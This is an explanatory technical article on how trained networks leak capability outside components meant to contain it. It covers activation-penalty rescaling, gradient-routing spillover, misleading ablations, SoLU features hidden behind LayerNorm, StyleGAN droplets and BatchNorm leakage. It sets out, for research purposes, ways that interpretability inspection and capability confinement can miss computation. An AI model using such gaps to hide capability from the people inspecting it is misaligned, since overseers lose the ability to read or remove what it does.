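# How neural networks route around imposed structure: capability leakage outside designated components

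## What does it mean for a network to route around an imposed structure?

A neural network is a mathematical function whose many adjustable values, called weights, are set during training. Ordinary training specifies what the network should output, but not where inside the network each skill ends up. Some researchers therefore add a rule to the training procedure or the architecture to keep a chosen feature or capability in a known place, where people can read or delete it. A network routes around such a rule when it satisfies the rule as written but still does part of the computation elsewhere.

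One motive for these rules is to make networks easier to understand. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compared studying a network's internals to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. That job is easier when each part does one thing. Another motive is control. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) argued that people might not need to understand a whole network to make significant safety guarantees, provided they could control the mechanisms behind a limited set of properties, such as hazardous knowledge.

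Training almost always uses gradient descent. A loss function summarizes the network's errors on a batch of examples as one number. The gradient lists how fast that number would change with each weight. The procedure shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats. Cloud and colleagues note that this procedure takes no account of internal mechanisms. A rule about the inside of a network affects training only if it changes the loss, the gradients or the network's connections.

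### The parts of a transformer

Transformers, the design behind today's large language models, process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), which starts the residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Layers come in pairs, an attention layer and then a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, each copying information from the stream at one token's position to the stream at another's. The MLP works on each position separately. Its up-projection, a matrix of weights, maps the stream's vector to a larger set of neurons, a nonlinear function transforms the neurons' values, and a down-projection adds the result back into the stream. At the end, an unembedding converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.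 The values that neurons and other units take on a given input are their activations.

Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays available to every later component until another layer cancels it. The stream is also crowded. Elhage and colleagues point out that a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model there are a hundred upstream neurons for every dimension.

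Before a layer reads the stream, most transformers normalize it. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the standard operation, LayerNorm, to stabilize and speed up training. For a vector x with H entries,

LayerNorm(x) = g · (x − μ) / σ + b

where μ is the mean of the H entries, σ is their standard deviation, and g and b are a learned scale and shift for each entry. (Implementations add a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.) Take g = 1 and b = 0. The vector (3, 1) has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and comes out as (1, −1). The vector (0.3, 0.1) has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1, and it too comes out as (1, −1). Multiplying the whole input by a positive number makes no difference to the output, so a faint signal and a loud one with the same pattern are the same signal to every layer downstream.

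The crowding in the stream is an example of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. A space of n dimensions has only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to store features. A network with two dimensions and five features stored only the two most important features when all five were often active. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Features stored this way can interfere with each other, since one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours, but this seldom happens when features are rarely active. A neuron in such a network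 responds to several unrelated things, so interpreting neurons one at a time often fails.

Those were toy networks, and their makers said it was very unclear how much of what they found would apply to real ones. Much of the work since has focused on sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that represent a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies of them in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and warn that superposition alone does not guarantee that a learned dictionary recovers the intended concepts.

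The last basic tool is ablation, which means switching off part of a network, by setting it to zero or to its average value, to see what changes.

### Form and substance

A legibility constraint is a rule imposed in training or architecture so that people can read, locate or remove something in a network's internals. Examples include an activation function that favours a few strongly active neurons over many weakly active ones; gradient routing, which masks gradients so that chosen examples update only chosen parts of the network; and weight sparsity, which forces most weights to be exactly zero. The designated component is the set of neurons, heads, weights or units that the designers meant to hold a particular feature or capability. Leakage is information or capability outside the designated component, or inside it in a form nobody intended.

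Every legibility constraint pairs a property that can be checked with a conclusion people want to draw from it. The constraint holds in form if the property is true, and in substance if the conclusion is true as well. Suppose a certain unit should be active whenever a text is about medicine, and on some text it stays at zero. This is easy to check, but it does not follow that the network represents no medical information. For example, Lamsiyah and colleagues describe sparse autoencoder dictionaries in which a specialized feature also carries a more general property, so the general feature stays inactive even though the information is present.

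Leakage separates the two. How much leakage is acceptable depends on the conclusion being drawn. Someone who wants a rough picture of what a layer does can tolerate a lot, but someone who plans to delete a dangerous capability and release the weights can tolerate very little.

### The simplest case

A single neuron is enough to show how a constraint can fail to achieve its purpose. The neuron takes an input x, has activation h = ReLU(w·x) and produces the output y = v·h. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weight w acts as an up-projection weight and v as a down-projection weight. To keep the activation near zero unless the neuron's signal is important, a designer adds a penalty on |h| to the loss. We can compare two settings of the weights at x = 1.

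| Quantity at x = 1 | w = 2, v = 3 | w = 0.2, v = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Output y | 6 | 6 |
| Activation h, which the penalty acts on | 2 | 0.2 |
| h multiplied by v | 6 | 6 |
| w² + v² | 13 | 900.04 |

The output is the same and the penalty is ten times smaller. The two networks agree on every input because ReLU(c·z) equals c·ReLU(z) for any positive number c. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) proposes using this property to give a solver smaller weights without changing the function, by scaling one layer and compensating in the next. Smooth activation functions such as GeLU lack the exact property, so the exchange is only approximate for them.

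Gradient descent makes this exchange on its own. Let the loss be (y − 6)² + λ|h|, where λ sets the strength of the penalty, and start at w = 2, v = 3. The error is zero, so only the penalty has a nonzero gradient, and it affects only w. The first step makes w slightly smaller. Now y is a little under 6, so the error term pushes both w and v up while the penalty keeps pushing w down. Together they move the weights slowly along the curve w·v = 6, towards smaller w and larger v. For very small steps, w falls at a rate of about λw²/(w² + v²), which is 4λ/13 at the start. The movement slows as w shrinks, but no term in this loss reverses it.

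A person who inspects h would correctly see that the neuron has nearly gone silent, but could not tell from this how much the neuron contributes to the output.

The problem is familiar from sparse autoencoders, whose usual training loss penalizes the size of the feature activations. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out that scaling the encoder's outputs down and the decoder's weights up can shrink the penalty arbitrarily without changing the reconstruction or the number of active features. The usual repair is to constrain the outgoing weights, for example by fixing each feature's outgoing weight vector at length one. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) describes doing this by removing the part of each gradient that would change the vector's length, taking the step, then rescaling the vector to length one to correct any remaining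 drift. An alternative leaves the outgoing weights free and multiplies each activation in the penalty by the length of its outgoing vector. In the toy case that product is 6 in both columns of the table, so the rescaling does not lower the penalty. Anthropic adopted this penalty in its *Circuits Updates* (2024), where its researchers called it their most important change to the training recipe.

Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, limits this escape but does not prevent it. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) proves that such a penalty, at its optimum, makes a ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights equal in size. In the toy case, both would be √6, about 2.45. Adding the activation penalty moves the optimum to a smaller w and a larger v, but only by a finite amount.

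Closing the channel completely causes the penalty to distort the output. With the outgoing weight and the penalty coefficient both fixed at one, a single-feature autoencoder with a target of 1 does best by returning 1/2, because moving closer to the target would increase the penalty more than it reduced the error. A network free to change its outgoing weight could escape the penalty without this distortion.

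"Routing around" describes where the computation ended up and doesn't imply a plan or an intent to hide it. In this example, gradient descent adjusted two weights to reduce the loss. The designer added the penalty to make h readable, but that purpose didn't affect the updates, because the gradient depends only on the loss. The same is true of large networks.

### Three causes of apparent leakage

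When a test finds a capability outside its designated component, there are three quite different explanations, and they call for different remedies.

**The loss rewards the use of an open channel.** When a constraint penalizes the intended route and another route does the same work with a smaller penalty, gradient descent moves the computation towards the other route. The rescaling neuron is an example. Normalization can also supply such a route, since it restores the scale of a faint signal without a penalty. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) came to suspect this in *Softmax Linear Units*, when an extra LayerNorm recovered the performance lost by making neurons more readable. This kind of leakage occurs because whatever the constraint forbids would help reduce the loss. In the toy models of superposition, a penalty on hidden activations removed the superposition but raised the loss. A designer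 can close the channel, but should expect either worse performance or leakage through the channel with the next smallest penalty.

**Updates spill into shared parameters.** This can happen even when the leak isn't needed to lower the loss. Suppose a designer wants to confine a capability to one weight, a, in order to delete it later. Examples of that capability (the forget data) pass through a weight s, which all data share, and then through a, giving an output of a·s·x. All other examples pass through s and then a different weight b, giving b·s·x. Every weight starts at 1, and the network trains on one forget example with x = 1 and a target of 2, while masking keeps b fixed. Because s is on the forget example's path, the squared error has a nonzero slope with respect to s, equal to its slope with respect to a. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 therefore raises both weights to 1.2. Deleting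 a afterwards leaves s at 1.2, so the output on ordinary data has changed from x to 1.2x. If the designer had frozen s, a could have reached 2 on its own with the same final loss.

This situation arises on a large scale in gradient routing. Cloud and colleagues applied their masks to a few selected layers, and only in the backward pass, which computes the gradients. Every component still takes part in the forward pass, which produces the output. The remedy for this kind of leak is to mask or freeze more of the network, but then the shared parts can no longer learn from the masked examples. Closing an attractive channel would not help here.

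Whether a network appears to route around an imposed structure can depend on how the experimenter ablates the designated component. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) observes that a transformer component has no null value, so every ablation has to put something in its place. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists the common choices: zero, the component's mean over a set of reference inputs, its value on a different input (resampling), or a constant chosen to keep the loss as low as possible. Zero is the simplest choice, but it is arbitrary because nothing about the network makes zero a neutral state for a component. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) separates a head's output into an average part and a part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. If later layers depend only on the average part, zeroing a designated component can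 break a behaviour that is computed elsewhere, and the experimenter will wrongly conclude that the capability was contained in that component.

The choice of ablation method can decide the result. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether a circuit, a small set of nodes and connections said to carry out one behaviour, works better on the band of inputs it was extracted from than on other bands. With resampled activations, the advantage was small but statistically significant in every model. With mean ablation, it was not significant in any model. With zero ablation, it disappeared, and its direction reversed in two Pythia models. Zero ablation had zeroed 71 to 95% of the connections, and accuracy fell below 0.4% in models with 410 million parameters or more, so there was little behaviour left for any circuit to explain.

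Zeroing can also make a circuit look complete when it is not. *Through the Looking Glass* reports that most of what a model adds to the residual stream at a given position pushes away from the token it ends up predicting. Keeping only the circuit and zeroing everything else removes that opposition, so the predicted token can score higher than it does in the intact model. The experimenter can then miss computation that happens outside the circuit.

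Patching, which copies part of an activation from one input's run into another's, can create a route that the network never uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate this, following a 2024 argument by Makelov and colleagues, with a three-number activation whose output is the sum of the second and third numbers. Input A gives (2, 0, 1), with output 1, and input B gives (0, 0, 0), with output 0. The first number differs between the inputs but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is zero on both inputs. The third produces the difference in output. Suppose an experimenter copies from A into B only the part along the direction (1, 1, 0). B becomes (1, 1, 0) and its output becomes 1. The patch has reproduced A's output without changing the third number, which produces that output in the unmodified model, and the experimenter could easily report that the capability is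 in the first two.

Redundancy can hide a leak from ablation experiments. If two pathways can each carry a behaviour, ablating only one leaves the behaviour unchanged, so each pathway looks irrelevant even though the network uses both. An experimenter who ablates components one at a time can therefore wrongly rule out every component involved in the leak.

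## How did features hide behind normalization in networks built to have readable neurons?

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic redesigned the MLP layers of a transformer so that more neurons would each respond to one recognizable thing. Their activation function, the softmax linear unit (SoLU), shrinks signals spread thinly over many neurons. It seemed to make neurons easier to read, but it made the models perform worse. An extra LayerNorm restored both the lost performance and the size of the signals SoLU had shrunk. The normalization made up for small activations, as a large outgoing weight did in the previous section's toy neuron, but without any weight having to grow.

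### Why SoLU favours single neurons

Many transformers used the activation function GeLU, which is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x). The sigmoid turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1, so each neuron passes on some fraction of its input, and that fraction depends on the neuron's own input alone. Elhage and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a softmax, which turns a whole vector into positive fractions that add up to one:

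SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x), where softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The multiplication is entry by entry. Neurons now share a fixed total, and because the exponential grows so quickly, a neuron with a somewhat larger value gets most of it. For example, the vector (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0).

A layer of eight neurons could, for example, represent a feature on a single neuron, as (8, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), or spread it over all eight, as (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1). The absolute values add up to 8 in both cases.

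For the single-neuron vector, exp(8) is about 2,981 and each of the seven zeros contributes exp(0) = 1. The active neuron's share is 2,981/2,988, or 0.998, and its output is 7.98. For the spread-out vector, exp(1) is 2.718 and exp(−1) is 0.368, so the eight exponentials add up to 12.34. Each positive neuron gets a share of 0.220 and outputs 0.22, while each negative neuron gets a share of 0.030 and outputs −0.03. SoLU therefore increases the ratio between the two vectors' largest entries from 8 to 36.

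A feature therefore passes through at full strength only if it sits on one neuron or a few. This penalizes superposition, which depends on spreading features across many neurons.

In preliminary experiments, models with SoLU and no other change performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Elhage and colleagues had expected such a loss if ordinary networks rely on superposition.

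### How LayerNorm undid the suppression

They then inserted an extra LayerNorm between SoLU and the down-projection because they suspected it might fix problems with the scale of the activations and make training easier. The performance penalty disappeared. They trained models from 1 layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters), and each performed like a baseline model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size. Most differences in loss were within 0.01 nats, out of a total loss of 1.6 to 3 nats. Seven downstream benchmarks showed no general trend, though the SoLU models did better at arithmetic and worse on TriviaQA. Nobody had tuned the training settings for SoLU, so the comparison may understate its performance.

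A short derivation shows what the extra LayerNorm does to SoLU. LayerNorm ignores the overall scale of a vector z, because a positive multiplier α scales both the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, and so cancels:

LN(αz) = (αz − αμ) / (ασ) = (z − μ) / σ = LN(z)

(The learned scale and shift come afterwards and make no difference to the argument.) SoLU's denominator, Σⱼ exp(xⱼ), is one positive number shared by every neuron in the layer, so it cancels in the same way:

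LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)) = LN(x · exp(x))

SoLU's denominator makes neurons compete for a fixed total, but nothing after the LayerNorm depends on it. Elhage and colleagues note that, numerical precision aside, one could train a model with x · exp(x) and switch to SoLU after training without changing the model's output. Only the activations between SoLU and the LayerNorm would change, and those are the ones researchers read.

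In the eight-neuron example, the single-neuron vector has a mean of 0.998 and a standard deviation of 2.64 after SoLU. LayerNorm changes the active neuron's value to 2.65 and each of the other seven values to −0.38. The spread-out vector has a mean of 0.095 and a standard deviation of 0.125 after SoLU, and LayerNorm turns it into (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1), the same vector that went into SoLU.

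| | Single neuron | Spread over eight |
|---|---|---|
| Largest entry before SoLU | 8 | 1 |
| Largest entry after SoLU | 7.98 | 0.22 |
| Vector length after SoLU | 7.98 | 0.44 |
| Vector length after LayerNorm | 2.83 | 2.83 |

The equal lengths are no coincidence. Before the learned scale and shift, LayerNorm gives every non-constant vector of eight entries a length of √8.

SoLU still has some effect after LayerNorm. The function x · exp(x) exaggerates differences between neurons within one vector, and LayerNorm can't reverse that. When the spread-out feature occurs alone, the gap between the positive and negative neurons after SoLU and LayerNorm is 2. When both features occur together, so that the input is (9, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1), the strongly active first neuron shrinks the gap between the weakly positive neurons and the negative ones to about 0.0001.

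This fits Elhage and colleagues' hypothesis that SoLU creates two tiers of features. Features aligned with neurons dominate whenever they are present. Other features have a large effect only when no aligned feature is active, because LayerNorm scales them up only then. In the larger models, the softmax and the LayerNorm each operated on separate subsets of the neurons, to suit computation split across several processors. A strongly active neuron in these models could therefore suppress only the weakly active neurons in its own subset, though informal experiments showed no substantial effect on performance or readability.

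SoLU thus keeps the activations of spread-out features small, but these features can still have as much influence as those with large activations.

### What evaluators saw, and where they looked

Elhage and colleagues tested whether SoLU made neurons more readable. They took 60 random neurons from a baseline model and 60 from a SoLU model at each of five sizes (1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers), plus 60 from a 16-layer model trained with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU, for a total of 660. Three of the researchers judged the neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, an evaluator typically saw about 20 snippets of text on which it fired strongly, and had one to two minutes to judge it. The neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of the strongest firings.

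In the models with 1 to 40 layers, the evaluators judged about 35% of baseline neurons and about 60% of SoLU neurons interpretable. With 240 neurons of each kind, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. At 64 layers the figures were 33% and 42%, a difference of about five neurons out of 60. That is roughly one standard error, so there is little evidence that SoLU helped at that size. Elhage and colleagues suggested that larger models might represent more sophisticated concepts, which are harder to recognize in two minutes, or that something about deep models weakens SoLU's effect.

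The model with LayerNorm alone scored about halfway between the baseline and the SoLU model. Some of the improvement therefore seems to come from LayerNorm, even though the evaluators read activations from before it.

One evaluator found a larger effect than the other two, rating about 20% of baseline neurons interpretable compared with their 40%. All three rated 60% of SoLU neurons interpretable. When the team compared notes afterwards, this evaluator seemed to have been less willing to ignore small activations. The pattern makes sense if SoLU mainly removed small activations from where the evaluators looked.

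The readable neurons were still useful. Before SoLU, the team had made almost no progress on the first MLP layer of any model. In SoLU models, they quickly found early neurons that responded to the token "die" in German, Dutch or Afrikaans, but not in English. In a one-layer model, they found a neuron that fired on base64 text (data encoded as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols) and made mixed-case fragments more likely as the next token. They therefore considered SoLU an improvement on balance, but warned that anyone who looked only at SoLU activations might wrongly believe they had seen all the features.

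The study's method made that mistake easy. Evaluators saw only text on which a neuron fired strongly, but according to the derivation, the extra features should be in the weak activations. In a note added after publication, Elhage and colleagues wrote that they had hoped a neuron that responds to one thing when strongly active would usually respond to one thing in general. Further experiments made them doubt this, especially when researchers choose an architecture because its strong activations look easy to interpret.

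*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a later Anthropic study, gives an example of how much the range of activations examined matters. It used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature in a small transformer that responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 98% of the tokens when the feature is strongly active but only 25% when it is barely active, so the top examples alone would make the feature look almost perfectly specific.

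Elhage and colleagues examined weak activations in one informal check. They chose a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right", especially as descriptions of body parts. One of them took about a thousand examples, from before and after the extra LayerNorm and across the range of activation strengths, and marked whether each fitted this description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. The sorter knew which side of the LayerNorm each example came from, which could have biased the result, though the team thought the effect was too striking to be an artifact.

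This check shows that LayerNorm amplifies unrelated faint activity, but not that the network uses that activity. LayerNorm enlarges every faint vector, including one that contains only noise. A stronger test would set the faint activations to zero before the LayerNorm in a trained model and measure how much the loss rises.

### Did superposition return, or did training get easier?

Elhage and colleagues argued that SoLU suppresses superposition and hurts performance, and that performance recovers when LayerNorm makes superposition possible again. They called this circumstantial evidence that transformers depend on superposition. Their original reason for adding the LayerNorm suggests that performance may instead have recovered because the LayerNorm made the network easier to train.

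There is good evidence that a LayerNorm between the activation function and the down-projection can help by itself. In *NormFormer*, Shleifer, Weston and Ott (2021) added one there in models that used ordinary GeLU, along with another after attention and learned scales in two other places. They did this to even out the size of gradients across layers, not to make neurons readable. In a model with 125 million parameters, removing only the LayerNorm after the activation function raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) from 15.88 to 16.14. The baseline with none of the additions reached 16.37. GeLU doesn't suppress spread-out features the way SoLU does, so the gain can't come from undoing that suppression.

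However, the gain looks too small to explain the whole recovery in SoLU models. Lowering perplexity from 16.14 to 15.88 reduces the loss by about 0.016 nats. In the SoLU experiments, a 5% change in model size corresponded to roughly 0.01 nats. At that rate, performing like a model 30–50% smaller would raise the loss by roughly 0.07 to 0.14 nats, four to nine times as much. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different data and model sizes.

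SoLU may also be harder to train than GeLU, which would leave more room for LayerNorm to help. The gradient for an outgoing weight is proportional to the activation it multiplies. In the eight-neuron example, the weights on the spread-out feature would get gradients about 36 times smaller than those on the single neuron, and could learn correspondingly slowly. LayerNorm removes most of that difference. If this is what happened, the two explanations overlap, because LayerNorm would make training easier partly by helping the network learn to use spread-out features.

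Replacing the LayerNorm with one fixed multiplier for the whole layer could separate these explanations. The multiplier would correct the overall scale but keep small vectors small relative to large ones. If performance still recovered, the case for superposition would be much weaker.

Matching losses also don't guarantee that the layers work alike. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a model-stitching experiment in which a linear map joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. Joining SoLU early layers to GeLU later layers gave a consistently higher loss than the reverse. The paper interprets this as a difference in how much the layers can express, which downstream tasks did not easily reveal. LayerNorm may therefore have restored SoLU models' performance without restoring everything a GeLU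 layer can represent.

Later summaries tend to state the result more firmly than the evidence allows. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) describes SoLU as having moved polysemanticity (one neuron responding to several unrelated things) into other neurons and the LayerNorm instead of eliminating it. The derivation proves that LayerNorm opens a channel for spread-out features, and the "left/right" check suggests that faint activity passes through it, but we don't know how much of the recovered performance depends on that channel.

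Some readers drew much broader conclusions. The forum post *Interpretability isn't free* took the result as a hint that the core of the problem is insoluble. A commenter on another forum post, *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, worried that interpretability methods might in general reward networks for looking simple while the important computation happens elsewhere. This experiment can't support such a general concern, because the training loss didn't reward looking readable and the readable appearance came from a fixed formula. The concern applies better to the researchers' choices, since picking architectures by their top examples selects for those that look readable.

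### What replaced SoLU

For a while, SoLU models were convenient for testing interpretability methods. *Neuron to Graph* (2023), which interpreted neurons automatically, used an open SoLU model with six layers of 3,072 neurons each because more of its neurons represent a single feature.

Anthropic's researchers meanwhile gave up on the approach for a reason unrelated to LayerNorm. Bricken and colleagues report training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition. Individual neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

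They explain the result with a model that has a single neuron, which can only fire or stay silent. Four features, A, B, C and D, occur equally often and never together, and each predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the right token with certainty whenever A occurs, but otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens. Its average loss is ¾ · ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, it is less readable, but the model always splits its probability between only two tokens, which lowers the average loss to ln 2, or about 0.69.

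They concluded that language models trained on the usual prediction loss will generally represent more features ambiguously rather than fewer features cleanly. Closing the LayerNorm channel would therefore not have solved the problem. The conclusion also means that a neuron with several meanings is not by itself evidence of superposition.

Instead, they left the network unchanged and trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations afterwards. They also changed how they judged readability, having a blinded annotator score 412 activation ranges from 162 features and neurons, with samples spread evenly from zero to the maximum activation. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator couldn't form any hypothesis about it, while the median feature range scored 12, where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The features were least consistent at low activations, though, and the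 team acknowledged that some mixed meanings might remain there.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the tools that followed, including transcoders, which reproduce an MLP layer's computation instead of only reconstructing its activations. One of these tools, Circuit Tracer, replaces a model's MLPs with transcoders and graphs how features influence one another on a given prompt. It holds the normalization denominators fixed while calculating each influence, which makes the graph easier to read but leaves out any influence a feature has by changing the denominator.

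Researchers still train networks to be readable. *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* (2025) used SoLU followed by normalization in small image networks to reduce interference between features. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) proposes a layer whose units combine their inputs by explicit logical rules. The rules are readable by design, but most of their inputs are still directions spread over many neurons. Barez and colleagues take the SoLU case as a sign that constraining one part of a network may leave the incentive for superposition in place. They cite this as a reason to constrain the whole network, for example through weight sparsity.

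## Where else does normalization carry information it was not meant to carry?

Normalization carried information in unintended ways before SoLU. Researchers ran into two such cases in image networks in 2019, and a 2020 experiment, also on image networks, measured how much a network can learn through its normalization parameters alone. The mechanisms differ from one another and from SoLU's. Since 2024, researchers have also removed normalization from trained language models to find out how much the models need it.

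### Droplets in generated faces

StyleGAN, an image generator from Nvidia, is a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates images and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real photographs. The generator works in stages, from a coarse grid to a fine one. Each stage has many feature maps, each recording how strongly one feature is present at every position on the grid. A vector called a style sets the scale of each map. A user can combine the coarse structure of one image with the fine detail of another by feeding different styles to different stages.

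A style can amplify some feature maps tenfold or more, which would disrupt later layers. StyleGAN therefore used instance normalization, which subtracts each map's mean and divides by its standard deviation. This makes every map equally strong, with the side effect of erasing any information in their relative strengths.

Most StyleGAN images contained a blob that looked like a water droplet. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, found the blob in every feature map from the 64×64 stage onwards, even when the finished image had no obvious blemish. This was puzzling because the discriminator should have learned to spot such a consistent flaw. They suggested that the generator used the blob as a spike large enough to control the normalization.

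A single large value could preserve differences in signal strength that normalization would otherwise remove. If a map has 64 × 64 = 4,096 positions, half at +1 and half at −1, its standard deviation is 1 and normalization leaves it unchanged. If the values are +2 and −2 instead, the standard deviation is 2, so the output is again +1 and −1 and the doubling is lost. But if one position is set to 640, it adds about 640²/4,096 = 100 to the variance, and the standard deviation is about 10 in both cases. After normalization, the gap between high and low positions is about 0.20 for the weaker signal and 0.39 for the stronger one, so the difference in strength survives. A larger value at that one position would shrink the rest of the normalized map further.

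Removing the normalization altogether eliminated the droplets and slightly improved image quality, but users lost their separate control over coarse and fine features. Karras and colleagues therefore replaced it with an operation they called demodulation. Let wᵢⱼₖ be the weight from input map i to output map j at spatial offset k, and let sᵢ be the scale that the style gives to map i. The new weights are

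w″ᵢⱼₖ = sᵢwᵢⱼₖ / √(Σᵢ,ₖ (sᵢwᵢⱼₖ)² + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the input maps were independent random noise with a standard deviation of one, the output would have a standard deviation of one too. Real maps can come out stronger or weaker than that, so strength can pass through without a spike. A spike would also achieve nothing, because the divisor depends on the weights and the style but not on what the map contains. The droplets disappeared from both the images and the feature maps, and users kept their control. A standard measure of the statistical distance between generated and real images barely moved, from 4.40 to 4.39 on a dataset of faces.

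The repair shows that the droplets depended on the normalization, but not that they carried information about signal strength, as Karras and colleagues hypothesized. *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN* (2021) attributes the artifacts more broadly to StyleGAN's architecture, which it says promotes selective growth in activation magnitudes. It notes that the artifacts don't appear when other systems use the same kind of normalization for style transfer, so normalization alone is not enough to produce them.

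Rare failures provide better evidence. In perhaps one image in a thousand, the droplet did not form and the image was severely corrupted. In the example Karras and colleagues show, the facial features are too strong at the 128×128 stage, the activations overshoot at the next stage, and several spurious droplets follow. We would expect something like this if the hypothesis were true, but whatever stopped the droplet from forming might also have corrupted the image in another way. An experimenter could test this by erasing the spike from the feature map of an uncorrupted image while holding the normalization's divisor at its old value. If the spike matters only through the divisor, the image should still come out uncorrupted.

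Instance normalization was meant to give users control rather than make the network readable, so this was not strictly a legibility constraint. But the network did learn to get around a real restriction during training, and the control that restriction was meant to provide still worked.

### Batches that give away the answer

Contrastive learning trains an image network without labels. Two random crops of an image serve as a query and a key, and the network has to match the query to its key among many keys from other images. Researchers set this matching task only in the hope that the network will learn features useful for other purposes. In *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, He, Fan and colleagues (2019) found that their network could do the matching task without learning good features.

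They suspected batch normalization (BatchNorm). Unlike LayerNorm, which uses the entries of a single vector, BatchNorm normalizes each feature using its mean and standard deviation across a batch of examples, so the result for one image depends on the other images in the batch. For example, a value of 5 is normalized to a positive number if the batch average is 3 and to a negative number if it is 9.

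The team split each batch of 256 images across eight processors, and each processor normalized its 32 images separately. A query and its matching key went to the same processor, so crops of the same 32 images determined the statistics for both. The wrong keys came from earlier batches, which had different statistics. The network could therefore pick the right key by detecting traces of the shared statistics, without recognizing what was in the picture.

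The fix shuffles the keys before sending them to the processors and restores their order afterwards, but does not shuffle the queries. A query and its key then get their normalization statistics from different groups of images.

Kaiming He and colleagues trained the network with and without shuffling. Without shuffling, accuracy on the matching exercise quickly rose above 99.9%, while accuracy at classifying images from the learned features soon began to fall. A variant that drew its keys from a memory bank did not have this problem, because its queries and keys already came from different batches.

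Shuffling is a more direct test than the StyleGAN repair, which replaced the whole operation, because it leaves BatchNorm in place and changes only which images share statistics. Still, He and colleagues wrote that leaked information was "possibly" the cause. They could have tested this further by training a probe to predict, from a query's features, which group of images it was processed with.

No legibility constraint was involved. The network reduced its training loss by using information leaked through the batch statistics, without learning what the training task was meant to teach. *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) lists other ways to prevent the leak, such as computing the statistics across all processors together or switching to LayerNorm. LayerNorm never combines different examples, so a transformer that uses it can't leak information in this way.

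The idea that batch statistics leak information soon became popular, and it misled some researchers about BYOL, a related training method. BYOL never shows the network non-matching pairs, so in principle the network could give every image identical features. Some researchers proposed that BatchNorm prevented this by leaking information about the other images. *BYOL works even without batch statistics* (2020) replaced BatchNorm with a form of normalization that uses no batch statistics, and the network still reached a competitive accuracy of 73.9%. This shows that BYOL can work without such a leak, though BatchNorm may well have leaked something in the original version.

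### What the scales and shifts can learn

After normalizing a feature, BatchNorm multiplies it by a learned scale, γ, and adds a learned shift, β. A typical network has only two of these parameters per feature, alongside millions of ordinary weights. In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) froze all the other weights at their random starting values and trained only γ and β.

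One of their networks had 110 layers and 1.7 million parameters. Trained normally, it classified 93.3% of test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes. When only its 8,300 scales and shifts were trained, it still reached 69.5%, compared with 10% for random guessing. With the same restriction, an 866-layer network reached 82%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a 200-layer network restricted in this way included the right class among its top five guesses 32% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

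Frankle and colleagues tested whether any few thousand trainable parameters would do as well by training two randomly chosen weights per feature in place of γ and β. Accuracy was 17 to 21 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and never exceeded 4% on ImageNet. Matching γ and β on CIFAR-10 took between 8 and 16 ordinary weights per feature. Each γ scales a whole feature and can switch it off, which no single ordinary weight can do. In the 110-layer network, 27% of the γ values ended up within 0.01 of zero, compared with 4% after normal training. Setting these values to exactly zero did not affect accuracy. Much of the learning therefore consisted of selecting among features that random initialization had already produced.

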